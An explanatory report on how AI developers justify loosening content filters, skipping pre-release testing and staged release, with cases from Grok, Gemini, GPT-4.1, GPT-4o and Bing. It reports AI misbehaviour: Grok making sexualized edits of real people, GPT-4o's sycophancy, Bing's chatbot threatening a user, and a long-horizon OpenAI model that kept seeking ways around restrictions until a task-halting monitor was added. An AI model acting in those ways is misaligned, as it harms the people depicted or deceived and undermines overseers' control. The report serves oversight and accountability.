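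Four groups measured the scale. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. It also described an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, covered an earlier period. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

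| Estimate | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | One AI model found women and another judged whether the image was sexual; people checked a selection | At least 41% sexualized women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted sorting, scaled up to all of Grok's images in the period | 65% sexualized, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
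| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January | Google's Gemini model judged clothing and apparent age; a person checked 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | One day in early January | Count of images identified as suggestive or "nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour |

The two largest estimates differ partly because they cover different things. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Its figure for children is the least certain, because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

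None of these figures is a count of images made without consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests. Some adult performers had asked for sexualized pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that when users tagged Grok in a reply, 97.5% were replying to someone else's post. That figure covers requests of every kind, so it does not measure the rate of abuse, but it shows how easily users could direct Grok at other people's posts.

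### What xAI and X staff had warned about

Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported these warnings, drawing on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A June post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

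The same reporting describes several weak safeguards. xAI had originally told staff who rated Grok's outputs to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it, but it had relaxed that rule by summer 2025. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. X usually found child sexual abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly edited photo would not automatically match any of them. That check had suited a network where people uploaded existing images. Once Grok could make new images on request, X needed a classifier that could assess images not in the database.

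Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that, according to one source, Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and objected to restrictions on Grok's image and video generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Around that time, three members of xAI's small safety staff announced they were leaving. These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and xAI did not give the reporters its side.

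Musk publicly held users responsible. On 3 January, he wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X said that it removed such material and permanently suspended accounts. Read as an exemption claim, this means that punishing users controls the hazard, so the image tool needs less filtering. But punishment comes after Grok has posted the picture, and by CCDH's estimate Grok was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute. Musk later also mentioned "adversarial hacking" of prompts. But words such as "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common in the image requests that Bouchaud collected, and those that Bouchaud quotes are blunt instructions that needed no hacking. X began restricting the feature on 8 January.

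### Is "truth-seeking" a difference or a choice of values?

The reasons for the two Grok failures have very different documentation:

| Failure | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Fewer guardrails make Grok "truth-seeking" | Stated at the time |
| July 2025 | A code update added outdated instructions | Given afterwards |
| July 2025 | Musk wanted Grok to reflect his politics | Inferred by others |
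| Edited photographs | Sexual content has helped new technologies succeed | Stated at the time, about "Spicy" mode |
| Edited photographs | Users are responsible, and some hack the prompts | Given afterwards |
| Edited photographs | xAI wanted more users | Inferred by others, including former staff |

The claim that a system is "truth-seeking" can be partly tested. If filters make a chatbot avoid true but unwelcome statements, loosening them should make its answers more accurate. The available evidence is not encouraging. In June 2025, Grok stated that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR considers that correct, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". After the July instructions, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's report on tests by the *New York Times*. By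 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, though it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion.

xAI offered no comparison showing that Grok's accuracy had improved. One wrong answer is not enough to tell whether Grok became less accurate overall, and a shift to the right is not an error in itself. xAI's next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said it would correct this.

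Even if accuracy had measurably improved, that would not have justified dropping protection against hate speech, because a chatbot can be right about most facts and still praise Hitler when someone goads it. The improvement would be a benefit to weigh against the harm. "Truth-seeking" has no bearing on the edited photographs, because they showed things that never happened.

The rest of the claim is a choice of values. Musk thinks a chatbot should refuse less, even if its answers offend people. It is legitimate to argue for that position, but no test of the model can confirm it. A reviewer should ask who has the authority to make that choice and who will be harmed. The argument for less censorship is stronger for a private story that an adult requested than for a public image of someone who did not ask for it.

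### The case for loosening a filter

Filters do cause problems. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can certainly build a check for children in images, but that guardrails slow responses, need more computation and sometimes block harmless requests. Such over-refusal can also defeat a developer's own policy. OpenAI loosened its written rules on sexual content in February 2025, but a later post on the company's user forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, complained that ChatGPT still refused what the rules allowed.

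In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions further. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company had since mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools, so it could safely relax the limits in most cases. He said ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December.

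OpenAI made a proper exemption claim at the time. It said that the old restriction applied to everyone because the company could not reliably tell who was vulnerable, and that better tools would let it protect those people separately. Both parts can be tested by measuring how often the age check mistakes a teenager for an adult and whether vulnerable adults are safer than before. The second test matters because an age check does not protect an adult in distress.

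Altman also argued from values that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, also reported his comparison with the way society treats R-rated films. But this comparison depends on the age check too, because an R rating protects children only if someone enforces it.

Adult mode did not launch in December as planned. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide in January 2026, and a spokesperson later said that adult mode had to wait for higher-priority work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. In March, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, anonymous sources cited opposition from investors and staff, and too much risk for too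 little business. The age checks had also reportedly made too many errors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, though that research would have been more useful before the announcement.

As of 6 September 2026, OpenAI had set no new date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile used its age prediction for a version of ChatGPT without romantic language, which it applies automatically to users it detects as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media had found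 that the teen version's guardrails did not work as promised. Those tests don't show how adult mode would have performed, but they are a reason to ask for measured results before accepting that new tools have made an old limit unnecessary.

### Questions to ask before removing a filter

1. **Which layer is going, and what does it alone catch?** X's database of known images was still there when Grok began editing photos, but it could not recognize new ones.
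2. **How do the remaining layers perform without it?** The developer should test them with hostile users, in the product where people will meet the model. A private chat and a public reply under a stranger's photo carry different risks.
3. **What result would prove the stated ground wrong?** If no result could, the ground is a choice of values, and someone with the authority to make that choice should approve it openly.
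4. **Does the harm fall on the user or on someone else?** An adult can accept a risk to themselves by choosing a less restricted chatbot. The people in the photographs had made no such choice.
5. **Does the substitute act before the harm, and how often does it fail?** Age checks can act in time if they are accurate. Suspending an account cannot undo a public post.
6. **Would a narrower change remove most of the false alarms?** Stability AI got better pictures of people by loosening its data filter, and still kept adult material out.
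7. **Who can change each layer, and does every change go through testing?** This should include system instructions and any code that adds to them, because a model that passed its tests can behave very differently after a one-line edit.

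## Checking the claim that a model can skip pre-release testing

Developers use the results of pre-release testing to decide how strong a model's content filters must be and whether to release the model at all. A developer that skips the tests has to make both decisions based on how it expects the model to behave. Testing can still look like the easiest safeguard to skip when a model seems unremarkable, because it prevents harm only if someone acts on the results, while a content filter stops harmful output directly.

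### What each kind of testing adds

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who wants to cause serious harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and decides beforehand which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If it needs more evidence, it adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and reviews by outside experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

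A model can contain a great deal of information about poisons and still refuse to share it, so a capability test reveals little about the protections around the released version. Red-teamers attack those protections and may also find dangers that nobody had written a test for. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes a further check called assurance evaluations. People outside the team that built the model run these tests and withhold the prompts from that team so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

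A system card lets outsiders see which tests the developer ran and gives them a baseline for judging the next model, though it adds no new tests. By early 2025, developers normally published cards even for unfinished products. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from that February, covered a model the company was releasing only as a "research preview".

When a card is missing, the developer may have skipped the tests, run them without publishing the results, or still be running them after release. If no tests were run, nobody knows whether the model has the fault. If the developer ran them but kept the results private, the hazard may be under control, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. Two releases in the spring of 2025 show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which of these has happened.

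### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), described the model as Google's most intelligent and labeled this first version "experimental".

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three relevant promises that Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, including the results of adversarial testing. That October it accepted a similar G7 code of conduct. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it also promised to explain any part that outsiders such as governments played in assessing its models' risks. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline for publication, so Google could argue that it was late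 at worst.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME, she explained that Google had already run safety tests, wanted feedback from a limited release, and would publish a model card at the full launch. Under this report's labels, the reason counts as stated at the time, although Google gave it only when a reporter asked.

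Days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The "experimental" label described Google's plans for the model and did not reduce the number of people exposed to any fault in it. A limited release can be a real safeguard, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019, which the next section covers.

The first card appeared 22 days after release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported the reaction of Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank. Bankston noted that the card lacked key results, such as details of red-teaming, and saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its testing, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model. Google called any suggestion that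 it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". What has come out since suggests that the answer differs from test to test:

| Test or document | Timing |
|---|---|
| Development and assurance evaluations | Before release, by Google's account |
| Tests for severe risks, such as hacking | Results published by 28 April; the card does not date the tests |
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | After release |
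| First model card | 16 April |
| Expanded card of 17 pages | 28 April |
| Longer technical report | Late June |

Google did not confirm when the UK institute got access until August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter about the release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes Google as saying that its models undergo checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that the institute received the model only after the public could use it, though most readers would take the quoted statement to mean that the institute had tested it before then. A statement that a model was tested is therefore of little use to a reviewer unless it includes a date.

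OpenAI also published late, with its report on the Deep Research tool coming 22 days after the tool's release that February. When TIME published its article in late August, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

### Google's better argument

The expanded card gives a much stronger reason for limited testing than the label "experimental". Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection. It sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level too. Gemini 2.0's results had therefore made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

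The prediction held, but with a smaller safety margin. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for one kind of hacking assistance. Google warned that a later version might reach the critical level in the following months, and said it would test more often and speed up its protections. When Google updated the model in May, it repeated some of the hacking tests. The new version solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, compared with 11 for the March version, and both solved 4 of 12 hard ones. The March version had stayed below the alert thresholds for biological weapons and deception, so Google did not repeat those tests.

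This exemption relies on a named earlier test, allows for a certain amount of progress, and lapses when a score gets too high. Its main weakness is that it assumes ability grows fairly smoothly. Google says it also tests after exceptional jumps in capability, and it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". A reviewer would want to know how large a jump must be to count as exceptional.

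Google's own practice was inconsistent. In its May 2025 announcement *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode, because it was "defining the frontier". It had described 2.5 Pro in much the same terms in March but released it without the same public delay.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company reasoned this way because its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

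The comparison was accurate. Google's card lists the scores that OpenAI reported for both models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 scored 69.1%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and o3 scored 83.3%.

That argument is reasonable for the most extreme hazards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published the same week, reports that neither model reached the company's "High" danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model that is weaker in all three areas probably wouldn't reach it either. But a system card also covers how well a model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which depends more on its training than on how capable it is, so a less capable model can be easier to misuse.

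Outside testers soon found signs of this. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, built a finance chatbot with a long set of security instructions and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report*, the company concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse.

SplxAI had a commercial interest in that result, and it keeps its full list of scenarios private. The test also favored the older model, because SplxAI reused instructions from its earlier work on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, and sometimes made things worse. Writing new instructions from scratch gave better results, but took the team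 four or five hours. So the finding may be better evidence of what happens when a customer switches models and keeps the old instructions than of GPT-4.1's inherent safety. Many customers would do that, and a system card comparing the two models could have warned them.

That summer Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in simulated scenarios. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, such as requests for detailed help with making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that these three "often looked somewhat more concerning" than its own Claude models. The more capable o3 cooperated less with misuse, which undermines the idea that a model below the frontier needs less scrutiny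 for it. But GPT-4o and o4-mini showed the same weakness as GPT-4.1 even though OpenAI had published system cards for them. A card for GPT-4.1 would have told customers more about the model without necessarily making it safer.

OpenAI's comparison with o3 was also of little use to those customers, who needed to know whether GPT-4.1 was as safe as GPT-4o. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* cites a gain of 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI expected many businesses to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

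### Who decides what counts as frontier

When CyberScoop asked about the missing report, OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, revised that week, and to a 2023 statement that it would prioritize testing models more powerful than the industry frontier. The framework covers any release that could plausibly cross a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model OpenAI offers to outsiders, and minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". When OpenAI fine-tunes a model below the High threshold (trains it further for a particular purpose), the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles unclear cases.

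The rule for minor updates is partly circular, since a developer cannot discover an unexpected increase without testing for it. Ordinary benchmarks may show a gain in ability, but they won't show that a model has become easier to talk into misuse. Bankston made a related point about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, noting that a fine-tuned version can behave very differently from its base model. A later section describes experiments on whether protections carry over to fine-tuned versions.

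Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company had committed to testing fine-tuned models and was now backing away. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and preferred that OpenAI withdraw the commitment openly rather than keep it on paper and ignore it. But Adler wanted the company to be clearer about the change.

OpenAI's later practice seems broader. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 and includes tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection and simulated conversations about mental health.

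### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 only partly fits here, because the company treated the update as routine and had no launch test for sycophancy to drop. But it shows what a reduced set of tests can miss even when a developer runs them. The explanation is OpenAI's own after-the-fact account, given a week after the release.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It then tried the model with a small number of users, who liked it. But OpenAI judged the results partly by the same kind of ratings, so the trial was unlikely to show that the model had become too agreeable.

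The safety tests mostly checked for harm by malicious users, but the users in this case were not malicious. Some expert testers sensed a problem but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and discouraged it in its public guidelines for model behavior. It was also researching emotional reliance but had not turned that work into a launch test. The company relied on the favorable quantitative results despite the expert testers' unease.

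The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced new launch rules:

- Problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch.
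- OpenAI will block a launch on experts' judgment or indirect measurements, even if user trials look good.
- Launch tests will include sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- Even small updates will come with an explanation of known limitations.

These rules give testers' doubts a formal place in the launch decision, which they lacked in the April launch, but none of them extends red-teaming to every update. By the time of the *GPT-5.1 System Card*, OpenAI had also added related tests to its standard pre-release set, covering emotional reliance on ChatGPT and conversations with people who show signs of delusions or mania.

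### How persuasion left the framework

On 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update began, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Until then, it had assessed before release whether a model could manipulate people into harmful acts or false beliefs. The o3 and o4-mini system card, the first under the new version of the framework, covered only the three remaining categories.

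OpenAI explained at the time that it had decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm had to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society.

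The claim is hard to check because OpenAI did not name the criterion that persuasion fails. Critics could have answered a specific criterion, by arguing about the damage a manipulated election might cause if it was severity, or by proposing a test if it was measurability. In the framework, OpenAI gave specific reasons for moving nuclear risks to a lower tier for research, including the difficulty of studying classified weapons work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion did not get even that lower status.

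OpenAI also relied on its guidelines for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). These measures are aimed mainly at people who set out to manipulate others, and do less to stop a model from manipulating the person using it. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, made a similar objection in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), warning that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people who know little about AI.

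This decision shouldn't be blamed for the GPT-4o failure. A persuasion test typically measures whether a model can change people's minds, and the sycophantic model mostly agreed with them, so it might well have passed.

The removal has a reasonable defense. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to assess before release and more ambiguous than, say, help with a chemical attack. Persuasiveness can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. But that experiment shows that researchers can measure persuasive ability. It is harder to decide how much of it is dangerous, and a developer needs a record of test results to do that.

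### How manipulation came back

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026 returned to the subject, listing "harmful manipulation" as one of four severe risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. It defines the term as the strategic distortion of human behavior and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

| | Before April 2025 | From April 2025 | May 2026 document |
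|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as a risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tested before release | Yes | No | No commitment; OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better |
| Danger levels | Yes | None | None; the other three risks have three tiers each |

OpenAI restored the category but not the test. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It prefers to control the risk by watching for misuse after release, which it already relied on in April 2025.

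The return appears to be mainly for legal reasons. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document as an explanation of how its practices align with emerging requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. The legal document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. One OpenAI policy can therefore cover a risk that another excludes, even when the evidence about that risk hasn't changed.

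The document falls short of reinstating pre-release testing, but the new listing still has some practical value. OpenAI has promised to review the document at least once a year and to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change, so it will have to explain itself if it drops manipulation again. Critics can also hold it to a definition.

OpenAI has some reason to prefer monitoring. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and only someone watching the accounts can see the pattern. But OpenAI cannot use monitoring to learn before launch that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one and so needs closer watching.

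### When less testing is reasonable

Developers reply that testing should be proportionate to risk, and they are right that it can't be the same for every release. OpenAI points out that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training, so it needs automated tests to keep up. Expert red-teaming is slow, as the work on the GPT-5.3-Codex filter showed. If every change had to wait for it, developers would rush the red-teaming or postpone improvements, including safety fixes. The emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions, for example, would have been pointless a month later.

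A developer who scales testing to risk still needs some evidence that the risk is low. Getting that evidence takes little effort if the developer runs automated tests on every release and decides in advance which scores would trigger slower tests. Google's alert thresholds work this way for severe risks. The same method could cover refusals and jailbreaks, where the new model would naturally be compared with the one customers are using now.

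The terms of the exemption also need to be settled before anyone has a particular model to release. The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, commit to a timetable for publishing reports, and name outside testers and give the dates of their work. Under those terms, calling a release "experimental" would not have changed Google's obligations. Deciding whether GPT-4.1 needed a card would also have required a fixed definition of "frontier".

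Developers should also state when an exemption expires. In its 2026 document, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. It also allows itself to leave a model's risk report unchanged if the model is "similarly safe or safer", but outsiders can check this only if they can see results for both models being compared.

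For GPT-4.1, a checkable exemption might have looked like this invented example:

> Many customers will replace GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. In the two weeks before release, OpenAI ran both models through the same automated tests for refusals, jailbreaks and obedience to customers' security instructions. The scores are attached. OpenAI did not commission expert red-teaming for biological weapons or hacking, because o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the automated tests in both areas and was still below the High threshold. OpenAI will commission it before letting customers fine-tune GPT-4.1, or if new methods raise the model's scores above o3's.

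A note like this takes perhaps a page, and outsiders could disprove it. OpenAI, for instance, would have had to explain why SplxAI's results differed from the scores on security instructions.

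## Checking the claim that staged release is not needed

Staged release limits the harm from faults that pre-release tests miss. Developers who want to skip it usually argue that waiting has significant drawbacks and, for their model, would prevent little harm.

### How staging works

A plan for staged release has to settle four things for each step:

- **Who gets access.** A developer can start with its own staff, then add chosen testers, then paying customers. It can also offer everyone the model but hold back its riskiest abilities, or publish a smaller version first.
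- **What the developer watches.** This might be complaints, alerts from monitors, or signs that someone is using the model for fraud.
- **What result permits the next step.** If no result could stop the release, the steps only slow it down.
- **What the developer can still withdraw.** The answer depends mostly on whether it has handed over the model itself.

A step in a staged release also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000 (an invented figure). A trial of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. That is a small trial for a company with millions of users. If the company skipped it and went straight to 100 million conversations a day, the model would fail in about 10,000 of them. The calculation assumes that early users behave like later ones and that somebody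 notices the failure.

Most companies host their best models on their own servers, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, which lets them take a model offline as well as enforce their policies. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon reported a way around their protections. As Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* recounts, the controls effectively forced Anthropic to take both models offline. They returned on 1 July, after further fixes. Taking a model offline stops further use, but it can't undo what users have already done with it.

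Other developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of such a model to run more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in a post quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*. A developer that publishes weights in stages can withhold the next version but can't withdraw those it has already published, so it needs stronger evidence before each step than a developer that hosts its model.

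### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. So in February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, measured by the number of weights, also called parameters.

| Date | Version published | OpenAI's position |
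|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | The larger versions were too risky to publish yet |
| May 2019 | 355 million | The rest would follow in stages |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The full model would follow in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat quotes the reasoning that larger models tend to write more reliably, so findings from a small one could guide decisions about the next. For example, when researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. Because the scores were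 so close, months of public use of the smaller version were decent evidence about the larger one.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat.

Many researchers thought the caution was excessive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

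The delay also did not stop others from copying the technology. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes several attempts to copy GPT-2 during 2019, some successful. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later changed his mind. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding.

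The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was too cautious, since we would see the same thing if the model was harmless, the delay helped, or misuse went undetected. A clearer weakness of the plan is that in August OpenAI said partners' findings and misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its mind, but not how much of either it would take. Even so, the delay lasted nine months and affected a research model that few people depended on, whereas releasing a harmful model could not have been undone.

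### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was also released in stages, but they did not stop a fault that had already appeared. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

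Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later. Microsoft has not explained why it went ahead without prior approval, so its reasoning in this part of the case cannot be checked.

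The trial had produced a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot calling itself Sidney had become rude. Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a preview with a waiting list, and within days users were posting similar exchanges. The chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and threatened another who had published its instructions. In a two-hour conversation, it told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

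Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it set limits of five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day. It said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. Within days it began raising the limits.

Because Microsoft hosted the chatbot, it could contain the problem ten days after launch. But it could also have started with a limit on conversation length, which was an obvious restriction, and relaxed it as evidence came in. The 1% figure also shows why a small trial could mislead. Long conversations were so rare that an average over all conversations would have looked good even if the long ones regularly went wrong.

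### "Real-world use teaches more than delay"

In its post of 15 February, Microsoft argued that "the only way to improve a product like this" was to have people use it. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could have discovered such behavior in a laboratory. Both gave this reason to explain failures that had already happened.

OpenAI later supplied better evidence for the claim. In spring 2026 it gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, but the whole sequence did not.

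OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

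The claim is right that use reveals faults that tests miss. But OpenAI learned this from a small group of users, while monitoring their use and able to stop it. That is a staged release, so the same evidence supports keeping the safeguard. A developer who wants to skip the stages has to show that a full launch would reveal something that a limited one could not. This can be true of very rare faults, or of fraud that works only on a large scale, and in those cases a larger release makes sense once the smaller ones have gone well.

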